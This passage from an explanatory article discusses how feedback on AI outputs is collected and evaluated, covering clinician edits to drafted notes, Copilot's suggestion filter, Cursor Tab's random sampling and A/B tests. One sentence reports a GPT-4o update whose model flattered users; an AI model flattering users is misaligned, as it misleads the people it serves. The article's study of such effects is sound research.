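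The draft also influences what people write. In Yao and colleagues' study, clinicians changed about 6% of the text in a model's drafts, but about 46% differed between the model's drafts and notes that people had written independently. Much of that gap is probably harmless variation in wording, but leaving a sentence in a draft is a much weaker endorsement than choosing to write it.

Products also determine what users can respond to. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used in 2022 to hide suggestions scoring below 15%. The score was probably the predicted chance that a user would accept the suggestion. If such a filter wrongly gives low scores to a useful kind of suggestion, users never see those suggestions and can't accept them, so the mistake never appears in the records.

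### What random assignment adds

Records of ordinary use show what people did with the outputs they saw, such as whether clinicians keep adding the same missing detail or users often complain about the length of answers. These records can't show that accepting suggestions leads to better code, because programmers who accept many suggestions may differ in skill from those who accept few, or may be doing easier work.

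Cursor Tab samples its suggestions, so chance partly determines which one a programmer sees at a given point in the code. This randomness lets its developers estimate which of the model's possible suggestions people are more likely to accept. They learn nothing about suggestions the model never makes, and they need fresh data from the current model, which takes one and a half to two hours to collect after each update. Developers can sometimes use older data instead if they know how likely the earlier model was to give each answer and reweight the data, much as a decision scoring rule reweights forecasts. Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't do this because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers in their data and those probabilities weren't available.

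An A/B test randomly gives some users a new version of the whole system. The result depends on what the developer measures, so OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update couldn't show whether the model's flattery was good for users.

For clinical notes, a developer could randomly assign visits to a model trained on raw edits or one trained on filtered edits. Experts would check a random sample of the finished notes, including unedited ones, against everything the clinician knew at the time. If 8% of notes in one group and 4% in the other still contained an invented detail, the trial would need about 550 notes per group, by the formula used for the shop trial. This would measure the errors that reach patients' records, but finding out whether those errors affect patients' health would take a much larger trial.
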